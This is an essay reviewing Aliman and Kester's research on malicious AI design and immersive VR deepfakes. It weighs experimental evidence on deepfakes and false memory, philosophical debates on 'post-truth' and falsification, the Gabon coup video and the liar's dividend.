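# Nadisha-Marie Aliman on Malicious AI Design, Deepfakes and Immersive "Post-Truth" Threats

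## Malicious design and immersive falsehood

Immersive falsehood is a fake reality built for malicious ends and experienced from the inside, usually through a virtual reality (VR) headset. Nadisha-Marie Aliman, a researcher at Utrecht University, and Leon Kester of TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, coined the term in 2020. They were studying AIVR, their abbreviation for artificial intelligence combined with virtual reality, and particularly its potential malicious uses.

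They set out the idea in two papers of December 2020. Their conference paper, *Malicious Design in AIVR, Falsehood and Cybersecurity-oriented Immersive Defenses* (2020), concerns how defenders might prepare for malicious uses of AIVR before anyone attempts them. In a short philosophical paper, *Facing Immersive “Post-Truth” in AIVR?* (2020), they ask whether malicious actors could use immersive falsehood to worsen the supposed "post-truth" condition of public life. They answer that this is the wrong question because they reject the "post-truth" label. Much of the worry in both papers depends on the expectation that a fake event people have lived through will mislead them more, and for longer, than one they have read about. Experiments can test this expectation, and a few have come close to doing so.

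### Harm on purpose

Malicious design means building or altering a system on purpose to do harm. Aliman and Kester locate it with a table that they inherited from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. In his *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Yampolskiy sorted dangerous AI systems by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment, that is, release into use) and by the cause, which could be a person acting on purpose, a designer's mistake, the surroundings, or the system itself. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, cut the eight resulting cells to four and filled each with things that had already happened. One example from each cell:

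| | On purpose | By mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A fraudster clones the voice of a company's chief executive and obtains about $243,000 | A face recognition system misidentifies people from groups that are scarce in its training data |
| After deployment | Security researchers tamper with the inputs of a finished medical AI and make it err | Face recognition fails once the Covid-19 pandemic has people wearing masks |

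Aliman and her co-authors found that nearly all the deliberate attacks on finished systems in their survey came from researchers looking for weaknesses, but they thought criminals might already be exploiting undisclosed flaws. They also conceded that some incidents fit more than one cell, and disinformation is an example. They put AI-made disinformation in the upper left cell, with systems that were malicious from the start. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks that also began from Yampolskiy's table, puts the use of a language model to generate fake news in the lower left, because the model was harmless until someone misused it. The second placement probably fits present conditions better. In 2020 forgers often had to build or adapt a generator and so controlled all of it, whereas those who use a company's finished product have to get past its safeguards.

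In the conference paper, they argue that AI ethics had neglected the left-hand column because work on ethical and safe design mostly aimed at preventing unintentional failures, which assumes a well-meaning designer. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, had already drawn the contrast with cybersecurity, where researchers publish attacks as readily as protections. AI safety researchers had written hundreds of papers on how to make a safe machine and, to their knowledge, none on how to make a malevolent one. Aliman, Elands and colleagues (2020), in *Error-Correction for AI Safety*, called deliberate malicious design "drastically understudied" and put it first because a malicious designer has full access to the system and can deliberately produce the failures that other researchers fear will happen by accident. Sometimes the designer only has to reverse the sign of the objective,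 the quantity the system works to maximise.

The charge of neglect was somewhat overstated even then, since Aliman and Kester cite a long 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. It no longer holds. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and covers malicious use first.

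### What counts as immersive falsehood

A deepfake is text, sound, an image, a video or a virtual scene generated or altered with AI to pass for genuine. The word dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate material made by swapping faces. Research on deepfakes still reflects that origin in its focus on deception. For *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) used a language model to help review 826 papers, 659 of which defined the term explicitly or implicitly. Of those 659, 94.7% covered deceptive purposes and 16.7% covered non-deceptive ones, with some covering both. A VR deepfake applies the same techniques inside a virtual scene, for instance by putting a real person's face on a virtual figure. Aliman and Kester already described such fakes as technically feasible in 2020.

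They define immersive falsehood as "the deliberate construction of fake immersive reality landscapes for malicious ends". Viewers watch an ordinary deepfake video on a screen, with the room still visible around it, whereas an immersive falsehood surrounds them and lets them look around inside it. Openly fictional VR, such as a horror game, is also immersive and may be just as frightening, but it is not presented as real.

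Attacks on headsets are a separate problem because they can injure the wearer without creating a false belief about the world. In *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality*, Tseng, Bonnail and colleagues (2022) studied techniques such as redirected walking, in which software steers the wearer's real path by rotating the virtual scene too slowly for them to notice. Developers use it to fit a large virtual space into a small room, but an attacker with a malicious app on the headset could use it to walk someone into a wall. Tseng and colleagues collected 19 scenarios of this sort in two workshops with eight researchers and designers, then built two demonstrations from published techniques. Since these attacks involve no false story to refute, the remedy lies in software security and in how researchers publish their findings on perception.

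Aliman and Kester's definition mentions the maker's purpose but leaves out whether anyone is deceived. Read literally, it would cover sexual VR scenes of a real person made without consent, even when every viewer knows the scene is synthetic. Aliman and colleagues treat that abuse under its own heading and observe that its makers do not mainly care about appearing authentic. It gravely harms the person depicted, but the argument about truth and memory concerns viewers who believe the scene records something that happened.

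### A news event that never happened

Aliman and Kester use immersive journalism as their worked case. It presents news so that the audience experiences an event from inside it. In the malicious version, someone fabricates the event with deepfake techniques. This could be anyone with the means to generate the scene and a reason to mislead. Aliman and Kester mention defamation and extortion as well as political disinformation.

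In an invented example, a viewer puts on a headset and opens what looks like a report from a demonstration. She stands in the crowd and can look around. A well-known official gives an order, police open fire, people near her fall, and her pulse rises. She takes the headset off believing that she has seen roughly what a witness saw, although the demonstration never happened.

Aliman and Kester have two reasons for expecting this to be harder to shake off than a false article. One concerns the body's role in perception. They draw on the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others, who hold that the brain constructs every mental state from signals from the outside world, signals from inside the body, and prior knowledge. On this view, feelings are part of perception and make people more confident that what they perceive is real, an effect psychologists call affective realism. A headset replaces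 many of the outside signals, and a frightening fake changes the bodily ones too. The wearer's fear, which the fake caused, then seems to her to confirm that the fake is real. Aliman and Kester add that the headset never shuts out the physical world entirely, because the wearer is still sitting or standing somewhere.

Their other reason is that they fear deepfakes can implant false memories, and that VR could make the problem worse because people remember virtual experiences well. They support the claim about recall with a 2019 experiment on virtual memory palaces, in which people recalled material better after learning it in an immersive setting.

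Neither reason is conclusive. People do react to virtual scenes as if they were real. Tseng and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants took a longer route to avoid walking over a virtual pit. But the participants knew there was no pit, so their detour doesn't show that they believed in it, and Tseng and colleagues say such illusions act on perception without directly affecting higher thinking. Viewers of fake news lack that knowledge because the report is presented to them as fact, so the pit experiment doesn't settle whether they would believe it. As for durable memory, participants in the memory palace study were trying to retain what they were shown, and a person who vividly remembers a virtual scene may remember the headset just as vividly.

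### Whether living through it makes it stick

The closest thing to a direct test is *Virtually True* (2009), an old, small study of children by Kathryn Segovia and Jeremy Bailenson of Stanford University. They showed young children a virtual double of themselves doing something they had never done, such as swimming with whales. Elementary school children who saw the double later reported more false memories than those who received no prompt, but so did those asked only to imagine the event.

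Studies of deepfakes on ordinary screens point the same way. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Face/Off*, told 436 people about film remakes, some real and some invented, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Each participant read about six films and for three of them also watched a clip, which in the case of an invented remake was a deepfake. On average 49% claimed to remember the invented films. The deepfakes made no reliable difference:

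| Invented remake | Remembered after deepfake | Remembered after text alone |
|---|---|---|
| *Captain Marvel* | 75% | 70% |
| *Indiana Jones* | 42% | 44% |
| *The Matrix* | 39% | 45% |
| *The Shining* | 40% | 39% |

The 49% is a loose measure, because Murphy and colleagues counted as a memory any answer from having seen the whole film to having only heard of it. They applied the same definition to both columns, so the comparison still holds. They then told participants that some of the films might be fabricated and asked how real each one was on a scale from 0 to 100. The invented films scored about 29 with a clip and 30 without, compared with 66 for the real ones, so the clips had not made the fakes harder to doubt. However, being wrong about a film remake is trivial and unlikely to raise anyone's heart rate.

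Older work on doctored images explains why a richer medium might not help a forger, and might even hinder one. In one experiment that Murphy and colleagues describe, researchers suggested to people that they had taken a hot-air balloon ride as children. Misleading text produced false memories in 80% of participants, while a doctored photograph did so in 50%. The proposed explanation is that readers have to imagine the event and later mistake what they imagined for a memory, whereas a photograph leaves them less to imagine. If that is right, a complete virtual scene should leave them less still. But the same theory of memory, called source monitoring, also supports the opposite prediction. People judge where a memory came from partly by how vivid and detailed it is, so a virtual scene they have stood in should resemble a real memory more closely than a paragraph does. In an older study that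 supports this prediction, people who watched a doctored video of a fellow participant cheating were three times as likely to sign a witness statement as people who were only told that such a video existed. However, being told that a video exists gives people much less to imagine than a full written account would, so this comparison overstates the advantage of video over text.

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger effect. The researchers showed 200 people 24 photographs, gave them an unrelated task, then split them into four groups of 50. The control group saw the same photographs again. The other groups saw either versions that AI had edited, for example by adding soldiers to a scene, or short AI-generated videos. Edited photographs led to significantly more false memories than unchanged ones. Videos made from the edited photographs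 had the strongest effect, producing 2.05 times as many false memories as in the control group. People who saw these videos were also 1.19 times as confident in their false memories as the control group. Adding movement to an altered image therefore seems to strengthen its effect on memory. The experiment cannot show whether altered images or videos mislead people more than words do, because no group read a false description of the photographs, and it did not test headsets.

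Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed experiments and surveys published up to April 2024 and found 22 that met their criteria. Only two measured memory, *Face/Off* and an earlier study of fabricated news stories, and neither found that deepfakes affected it more than text did. Two studies found that people rated deepfakes as more credible than text, and two found no such advantage. All 22 measured their outcomes immediately, so they did not test Aliman and Kester's expectation, which is about durability. Ching and colleagues point to the sleeper effect, in which people remember a message after they have forgotten the reason to distrust it. A deepfake that initially has no more effect than text might therefore have more a month later.

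Immersion has not been shown to plant false memories of news events more effectively than plain text, but the expectation that it would has not been refuted either. Researchers could settle the question by presenting the same fabricated event in a headset, on a flat screen and in print to adults who believe they are following the news, then interviewing them a second time some weeks later. Ethics approval would be harder to get, because testing the bodily half of the theory would require a fake that disturbs participants.

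### Detection, generated worlds and real cases in 2026

People are poor at spotting deepfakes and overestimate their ability to do so. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, asked 110 people to judge 40 videos from each of two research collections, half of them fake. Participants were right 63.3% of the time on one collection and 59.5% on the other; guessing would give 50%. They learned the correct answer after each video, then judged the same videos again and reached about 68% on both collections. They missed fewer fakes the second time but mislabelled real videos as fake just as often. Some of the improvement may come from remembering the answers. Participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Automatic detectors had scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on one of the two collections.

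Those figures may well overstate how well ordinary viewers spot fakes, since they have no warning that half of what they are about to see is fake. Visible flaws give some protection for now. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) report from three studies that distortions and deepfake artifacts can lower a video's credibility. That protection shrinks as generators improve. All of this concerns flat video, and how well people would spot fakes inside a headset is an open question.

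Building a fake place has become much easier technically since 2020. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, used AI to turn a written prompt into a scene that a user could explore in real time at 24 frames a second, and kept the scene consistent for a few minutes. It ran on an ordinary screen, but a forger in 2020 would have needed a team of modellers to achieve as much.

Documented harm from AI fakes still comes from non-immersive media. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI-generated content in scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, though systematic data on how common or severe these harms are remain limited. The literature also contains warnings about fabricated news events in VR. Nonny de la Peña, a pioneer of immersive journalism, said in 2017 that VR could be used for propaganda. In a later paper, *AI-Related Misdirection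 Awareness In AIVR*, Aliman and Kester cite her remark and other researchers' view that misinformation in VR is a "real and relevant" threat, but they point to no incident.

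## Whether fakes can end truth or scientific testing

Aliman and Kester's argument about truth does not depend on how often anyone has faked a news event in VR. They suppose that immersive falsehood could become realistic enough to fool even scientists, and ask what people would then lose. They start from a worry that the VR researcher Mel Slater and colleagues had recently raised. Society assumes that the senses give people "ground truth", and VR could separate what people sense from what is actually so. Aliman and Kester reply that nobody ever had ground truth of that kind. Their argument has four premises:

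1. People have never had direct access to reality, because feeling and theory shape what they perceive.
2. Social reality rests on consensus, but physical reality does not.
3. Observation never proves a theory, so fakes cannot take away a proof that never existed.
4. Fakes can corrupt the material people use to refute hypotheses, but no single refutation was ever conclusive.

They conclude that fakes could seriously slow the search for truth but not end it, so the damage is "of degree and not of kind". On this view, people live in neither a "post-truth" age nor a "post-falsification" age, in which nobody could refute a false hypothesis.

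### Perception, consensus and the word "truth"

The claim about feeling is Barrett's affective realism. An anxious person, for example, may see a stranger's blank face as hostile and feel sure that the hostility is in the face. Theory shapes perception too. Aliman and Kester borrow Barrett's example of Pluto, which exists whatever anyone thinks of it but is a planet only under some definitions. Expectations also influence what a scientist treats as information and what as noise. Aliman and Kester even describe ordinary waking experience as a virtual reality that the brain generates and the physical world constrains. On this view, a headset adds another layer to perception that is already indirect.

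Indirect access can still get worse. A doctor who reads X-rays never sees the bone, but she learns less about it when the machine breaks. The premise implies that VR can't cut people off from perfect contact with reality, since they never had it, but it doesn't settle how much reliability they could lose. Affective realism even strengthens the worry, because it helps explain why a frightening fake would convince people.

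Social reality includes things such as money, which has value only because people accept it. Aliman and Kester follow the philosopher Vittorio Bufacchi, who links the impression of a "post-truth" era to the habit of equating truth with consensus. They prefer to reserve the word "truth" for science and call this a "deflationary" use. Philosophers usually use that term for the view that calling a statement true adds nothing to it, so "it is true that snow is white" means only that snow is white. That view applies to all statements, including those outside science.

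Much of the case against "post-truth" depends on this choice of words. People who use the label generally mean that facts have lost influence over voters and politicians, and Aliman and Kester concede that AIVR may "profoundly distort" social reality and some democratic processes. A reader could accept their whole argument and still worry about public life. The division also fits news badly, because whether police fired on a crowd is a physical fact that no consensus can change, but it is not a scientific theory.

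### Proof and refutation

The philosopher Karl Popper held that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a black one counts against the claim. Scientists therefore cannot prove a theory by accumulating observations; they can only test it in ways it might fail. If so, science has no proven theories that fakes could undermine by making observations unreliable.

The same asymmetry creates a harder problem, because if knowledge grows by refutation, anyone who corrupts the refuting evidence attacks that process. Aliman and Kester call this a legitimate concern for science, history, forensics and journalism. They respond with the Duhem–Quine thesis, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, which holds that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory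 and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Scientists drop a theory after it has failed repeatedly in different settings, or when a better rival appears. A forged result would lead them to accept one more wrong background assumption, which later criticism could still uncover.

They also draw on the physicist David Deutsch's idea that science looks for explanations that are hard to vary. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons, and changing the details would ruin the explanation. A myth about a grieving goddess also explains winter, but a different goddess would work just as well. Slower experiments would delay the search for hard-to-vary explanations but could not end it permanently.

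I would not let the third premise carry much weight, because refutation depends on trusted observations as well.

To reject "all swans are white", someone has to accept a report of a black swan. If anyone can forge footage, a defender of the theory can dismiss every black swan on film. The Duhem–Quine thesis makes this easier because it lets people blame a failed prediction on a background assumption, such as the assumption that the recording is genuine. This excuse sounds more reasonable as fakes improve.

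The conclusion is probably still right, but it is modest. Aliman and Kester deny that fakes could disrupt falsification "terminally" or "irreversibly", so their claim would hold even if fakes delayed it by fifty years.

### How much a video tells its viewer

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis instead measures the damage by how much information videos carry, which he argues deepfakes reduce. Harris explains this in *Real Fakes* (2022) with Fallis's comparison to snakes. The colours of the venomous coral snake warn predators off, but some harmless king snakes look much the same. How much a predator can learn from the colours depends on how much more likely a venomous snake is to have them than a harmless one.

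In an example with invented numbers, a viewer thinks it equally likely that an official did or did not order police to fire. If he did, the chance that a video showing it would appear is 0.9. If he did not, the chance that a convincing video would appear is *f*. By Bayes' rule, once the viewer has seen a video, the probability that he gave the order is 0.9 / (0.9 + *f*).

| Chance of a fake video (*f*) | Probability that he gave the order |
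|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 |

In the last row the viewer is back where she started, and the video has told her nothing.

The number of fakes does not determine *f*. Harris points out that most deepfakes are pornographic and probably do little to weaken footage of a politician's speech as evidence. *f* can also be high before any relevant fake exists. Harris imagines political opponents who are about to fake a video of a candidate using a slur, but stop because a genuine one turns up. Viewers of the genuine video believe something true, but it is doubtful whether they know it, because they could so easily have been fooled.

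Aliman and Kester answer Fallis in a footnote. They write that his result belongs to a Bayesian view of science as the collection of justified beliefs, and that deepfakes do not put truth at risk on Popper's and Deutsch's view. This reply works better for theories than for events. "He gave the order" and "someone forged the video" are rival explanations that both fit the same footage. To choose between them, a viewer needs to know, among other things, how easy the forgery would have been, so *f* still matters.

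Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that deepfakes may produce more false positives but think the threat could still be negligible. They too draw on animal signals, which survive mimicry when sender and receiver share an interest, when faking is difficult or burdensome, or when others punish cheats. Receivers may also keep responding to an unreliable signal if mistakes do them little harm. For example, an insect that loses little by visiting a flower without pollen may keep visiting, even where such flowers outnumber those with pollen. Fakers also need the signal to stay credible, or their fakes stop working. This last point assumes that fakers want to be believed, but Harris describes a propaganda strategy that floods the public with incompatible stories, and its users gain if people stop believing anything.

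### Events nobody can repeat

A chemist who distrusts a published result can repeat the experiment, but nobody can rerun a protest. Aliman and Kester recommend checking historical and forensic sources for contradictions within and between them, since Popper held that inconsistency establishes falsehood. But two conflicting videos show only that at least one is wrong, and a careful forger will avoid contradictions.

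The philosopher Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings keep testimony honest in two ways. First, they correct it after the fact. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until he had to surrender a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. Second, and more important in Rini's view, people speak more carefully about public events because someone may have recorded those events.

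Rini worries less that people will believe deepfakes than that they will distrust every recording. After a few public disputes in which a politician dismisses damaging footage as fake, people might treat a recording as no better evidence than a painting, which is only as reliable as its maker. This overlaps with what Aliman and Kester call automated disconcertion, confusion that arises from the mere existence of deepfakes. Deepfakes also make corroboration easier to fake. In the example above, with *f* at 0.3, a second independent video would raise the probability from 0.75 to 0.9, but that gain disappears if a forger can supply two videos as easily as one.

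Rini's account supports the concession that fakes can corrupt refuting evidence, since the Nixon tape refuted a denial. It weakens the claim that the damage is only a matter of degree. If recordings stop working like perception and become just more testimony, they have changed in kind, even if inquiry as a whole survives. But Rini calls the predicted consequences speculative, and gives examples but no measurements to show that recording has made people more truthful.

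Courts have to decide whether evidence is genuine by a deadline. In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) assume the worst case, in which fakes cost nothing to make and no test can tell them from genuine media. They still expect American courts to cope, because courts have long dealt with lying witnesses and doctored photographs. Opposing parties challenge each piece of evidence, and jurors hear about the context of footage as well as seeing it. They argue that people alarmed by deepfakes confuse reality with recordings of it.

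This is good support for Aliman and Kester's view that inquiry can continue without trustworthy recordings, but losing them still does harm. The side with the burden of proof loses if its evidence is too weak, so a victim whose only evidence is a genuine recording may lose a case she would once have won. Diamantis and colleagues believe that a solution for courts could also work outside them, but voters cannot cross-examine witnesses or postpone the election. In 2024, New Hampshire residents received calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote. The consultant responsible later faced criminal charges and a fine, but these could not restore any missed votes.

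### Faked photographs before deepfakes

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, rejects Rini's starting point. He argues that viewers relied on a social practice, much as someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed and maintained it. They never relied on recordings as they rely on their own eyes. On his account, photographs deserve trust when photographers and editors follow suitable norms and punish those who break them. People already broke those norms with misleading editing before deepfakes arrived, so deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat worse.

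Habgood-Coote's historical examples are the best evidence for "degree and not kind". In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on. In 1871 Eugène Appert faked photographs of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He photographed actors, replaced their heads in the pictures with those of real Communards, and sold the results as genuine. Habgood-Coote notes that a historian in the 1930s still took them for real photographs of staged events. Scholars eventually identified them as montages, which fits Aliman and Kester's prediction, but the error lasted some sixty years.

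Habgood-Coote also supports their premise that people never had direct access to reality, at least for recordings. His other reason for calm is much less reassuring after the detection experiments of 2026. He observed that most deepfakes were crude and took skill to make, citing a 2022 fake of Volodymyr Zelensky whose head sat off-centre on his neck. The norms he describes also developed among professional photographers, who, unlike anonymous forgers, had reputations to lose.

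### Attacks on science itself

Science should be where Aliman and Kester's argument works best, since scientists can repeat their tests. They looked for the weak points themselves. In *Epistemic defenses against scientific and empirical adversarial AI attacks* (2021), they gave that name to the deliberate use of AI-generated material to distort knowledge in science or engineering. Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Immoral programming*, describe three forms of attack, which they considered feasible but not yet prevalent:

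- **Fabricated data.** Other researchers had used a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to write false reports of cyber threats. Security experts labelled most of them as true. Such reports could also corrupt automated defenses that learn from them.
- **Fabricated papers.** An attacker could flood a field with them to suggest that scientists cannot agree, or to make a weak security method look well tested. Publishers had already withdrawn more than 120 computer-generated gibberish papers by 2014.
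- **Fabricated reviews.** In a small study, reviews written by GPT-2 misled experienced reviewers. Someone with a financial motive could use them to push a paper through or block it.

They respond with a "cyborgnetic" defense. They define a cyborgnet as a unit that joins someone able to create and understand explanations, so far only humans, with things that cannot, such as tools, ideas or present-day AI. Both an attacker and a scientist form a cyborgnet when they work with a language model. Seven of the defense's ten strategies use the pairing to make both partners more creative, for instance by having the model produce rival continuations of a student's argument for the student to criticise.

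Under the other three, scientists should put explanations before data, judge content without regard to its source, and attack their own best theories. The quality of an explanation does not depend on who wrote it, so a critic does not need to find out whether a machine did. Aliman and Kester propose a screening stage before peer review, with a human evaluator, to reject texts that explain nothing. They also favour registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's design before the results exist. They say the defense can offer resilience but not immunity, and should not be fully automated. They report no trial of it.

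Ignoring the source makes sense for a mathematical proof or a theoretical argument, which readers can check for themselves. It also spares journals an endless contest between generators and detectors. But the screening stage depends on the authors' conjecture that AI cannot create explanations, which they formed when GPT-3 was the leading example. Current models can write sound technical explanations, so a forger's paper could now pass the screening.

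Fabricated data are the harder case. Suppose a paper reports a drug trial with a plausible mechanism, a careful design and invented patients. Criticizing the explanation will not expose the fraud if the explanation is a good one. A registered report reduces the temptation to invent a striking result, but it does not show that the trial took place. Readers have to trust the source, inspect its records or repeat the work. Habgood-Coote's norms matter here because they apply to sources, which scientists should disregard under the cyborgnetic defense.

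It can take years to repeat a trial that someone could have invented in an afternoon. Harris cites work by Emmanuel Genot and Erik Olsson, who found that fraudulent results are typically easier to find online than their retractions and receive more media attention.

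## Anticipating attacks with fiction and counterfactuals

Correcting a fake after it has spread can take years, so Aliman and Kester also want defenders to imagine attacks before they happen. In *Malicious Design in AIVR, Falsehood and Cybersecurity-oriented Immersive Defenses*, they propose using design fictions to develop defenses. A design fiction is a written story, prototype or virtual scene that shows a possible technology in use, and is meant to help people prepare for the future rather than predict it. Experts could also build design fictions together in VR, using AIVR to defend against its own misuse.

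Aliman and colleagues write such fictions as threat models, which describe what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A threat model for a fabricated news event in VR might describe an attacker who wants to discredit an official, has studied footage of him, and can generate a convincing scene but cannot stop reporters from visiting the street where the event supposedly happened. That last detail is useful to a defender because anything the attacker cannot do is a possible basis for a defense.

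### From real incidents to imagined ones

Their *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* contains the fullest open account of the method. An AI observatory monitors AI incidents and advises policymakers. The authors begin with past events and look for downward counterfactuals, which are plausible ways in which those events could have turned out worse. Risk analysts had already used this technique for earthquakes and terrorist attacks. For AI, the procedure has six steps:

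1. Record AI incidents that have really happened, including demonstrations by security researchers.
2. Sort them into the four cells of the risk table.
3. Group similar incidents within each cell into clusters.
4. Take each incident in turn and try to think of a plausible worse outcome, within a self-imposed time limit. Rate the harm of that outcome, and discard the incident if the rating is below a threshold.
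5. Trace the remaining incidents back to their clusters.
6. Write a fiction for each of those clusters and derive defenses from it.

The harm scale runs from 1 (almost no harm) through 2 (minor), 3 (major) and 4 (lethal) to 5 (existential). Aliman and colleagues set the threshold at 4, partly because people should disagree less about whether an outcome is lethal than about degrees of lesser harm. They call the scale oversimplified and use it only for illustration. Eight of their 15 clusters passed:

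| Cause and timing | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose, before deployment | Defamation, harassment and sextortion; disinformation; non-consensual voyeurism; research on malicious AI; automated disconcertion | Cybercrime such as impersonation fraud; espionage |
| On purpose, after deployment | Research on flaws in deployed AI | None |
| By mistake, before deployment | Automated peer pressure (social pressure online that nobody consciously exerts) | Biased AI; AI that performs badly; policing tools that threaten privacy; AI based on pseudoscience; persuasive and targeted AI |
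| By mistake, after deployment | Failures in unforeseen conditions | None |

The resulting fictions are short paragraphs without characters or plot. In the one on disinformation, the attacker makes fake material that seems to confirm a conspiracy theory, and a believer responds with lethal violence. Aliman and colleagues cite a precedent, the "Pizzagate" case, in which a man fired a rifle in a pizzeria because he believed a false story about captive children. For failures caused by mistakes, they replace the threat model with a statement of what the designers wanted, what they did not know and what went wrong.

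To find a defense, they ask how the same fictional events could have ended without a death. In one fiction, a target of deepfake harassment dies by suicide. As a defense, they propose software that detects a surge of abuse on social media and alerts a human operator, who can ask social services to contact the target.

### Gabon and the imagined worse case

Automated disconcertion is the cluster closest to the argument about truth. Once deepfakes exist, people may mistake a real recording for a fake or a fake for a real one, or they may lack the time and money to find out which it is. Aliman and colleagues' main example is a failed coup in Gabon, which they believe arose partly from the false belief that a presidential video was a deepfake.

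President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. His government released a few pictures and a silent video, followed by a New Year's address in which he looked stiff and blinked about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average rate. A week later, soldiers announced on state radio that they had formed a "national restoration council", but their coup collapsed within hours.

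Experts consulted for Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video that Helped Bring* (2019) could not settle whether the address was genuine. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had twice run against Bongo, argued it was a deepfake. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, thought something looked wrong, and the detection company Deeptrace Labs thought it was not a deepfake, but neither was certain. The activist Marc Ona Essangui suspected the government of hiding Bongo's condition, but he believed the man on screen was Bongo and that a stroke could explain the changes. Later forensic analysis found no manipulation, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019).

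The video was therefore very probably genuine, and some people did take it for a fake. It is much less clear that this mistake helped cause the coup. According to DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019), the coup leader justified the coup by saying that the address "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to carry out his duties. A genuine recording of a sick man could raise the same doubts, and DW does not report that the soldiers called it a deepfake. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* notes that Gabon Review, a local news site, was already asking in January 2019 whether the video was a deepfake, but that suspicion may not have influenced the soldiers.

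In the imagined worse case, an attacker exploits the public's confusion to wage information warfare on social media. The attacker has full access to the AI system and has learned something about the targets from public sources and by tricking people into revealing information. He presents the confusion as evidence that the "post-truth" age has arrived, then adds AI-generated disinformation. The result is deadly political unrest or even civil war.

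This fiction differs greatly from what happened in Gabon. DW reported that two of the soldiers had died, so if the video did help cause the attempted coup, the real event had already reached level 4. In a closer counterfactual, the coup would have succeeded or the army would have split. That scenario would also have led to a more specific defense. The government had offered only recordings to people who distrusted them. A meeting between Bongo and independent journalists could have refuted the deepfake theory, even if it confirmed that he was ill.

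Aliman and colleagues call guidelines for this cluster "daunting to formulate" and suggest, as a small first step, that people avoid making the confusion worse. Alarm about deepfakes as a threat to knowledge could add to it by making the public less certain of everything. They therefore want researchers from several disciplines to study AI-aided deception in science, including its effects on public confusion. For the weaponised version, they add little beyond strong institutions and lifelong learning.

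The advice is sensible, but it conflicts with another of their guidelines. They suggest that society can protect victims of defamation by learning scepticism towards AI-generated content, as it did with doctored photographs. But people who can't tell which content is AI-generated may also doubt genuine recordings. Aviv Ovadya, a disinformation expert interviewed by MIT Technology Review, warned that those who spread disinformation want "not for you to question more, but for you to question everything".

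### The liar's dividend

Liars can exploit automated disconcertion, though it can also occur without them. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit someone gains by falsely calling a true recording or story fake. In *Malinformation, Deepfakes, and Cyber Warfare*, Donnelly and Wilson describe Gabon as an example, but that would require someone who knew the video was genuine and profited by denying it, and the reporting identifies no such person. The two concepts overlap, since Aliman and colleagues include deliberate mislabelling in automated disconcertion. But sincere doubters need better evidence, whereas liars already know the truth, so they need to face some consequence for denying it.

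Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured the benefit in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real, embarrassing statement by one of four former politicians, two from each main party. All five experiments used written reports, but in two of them some participants saw a video instead. Some participants then read an invented reply in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. One version appealed to uncertainty about what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

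After written reports, appealing to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with no reply, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw one of the false claims. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile. Falsely claiming misinformation worked better than apologising and at least as well as a simple denial, though fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

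The same tactic mostly failed against video, with no reliable gain in three of the four tests. In the other, in November 2022, the politician blamed opponents and the gain was 0.14 standard deviations. The wording may explain part of the difference between text and video, because the politician called the video a deepfake but merely denied the written story. The false claims also had no significant effect on trust in the media. This is evidence against the idea that each such lie spreads general distrust, although the experiments could not measure the effect of hearing the excuse for years.

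Video may offer less protection now than it did then. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments with video, and the tools for making deepfakes have improved greatly since 2022.

A case from September 2025 shows how hard it can be to identify a liar's dividend. Reporters asked Donald Trump about footage of someone throwing a bag from an upper window of the White House. He called it "probably AI", although his press team had indicated it was real, according to AM 920 The Answer's *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so*. A White House official told Time that a contractor had been doing maintenance. Newsday reported that Farid found the shadows physically consistent and detected no AI watermark.

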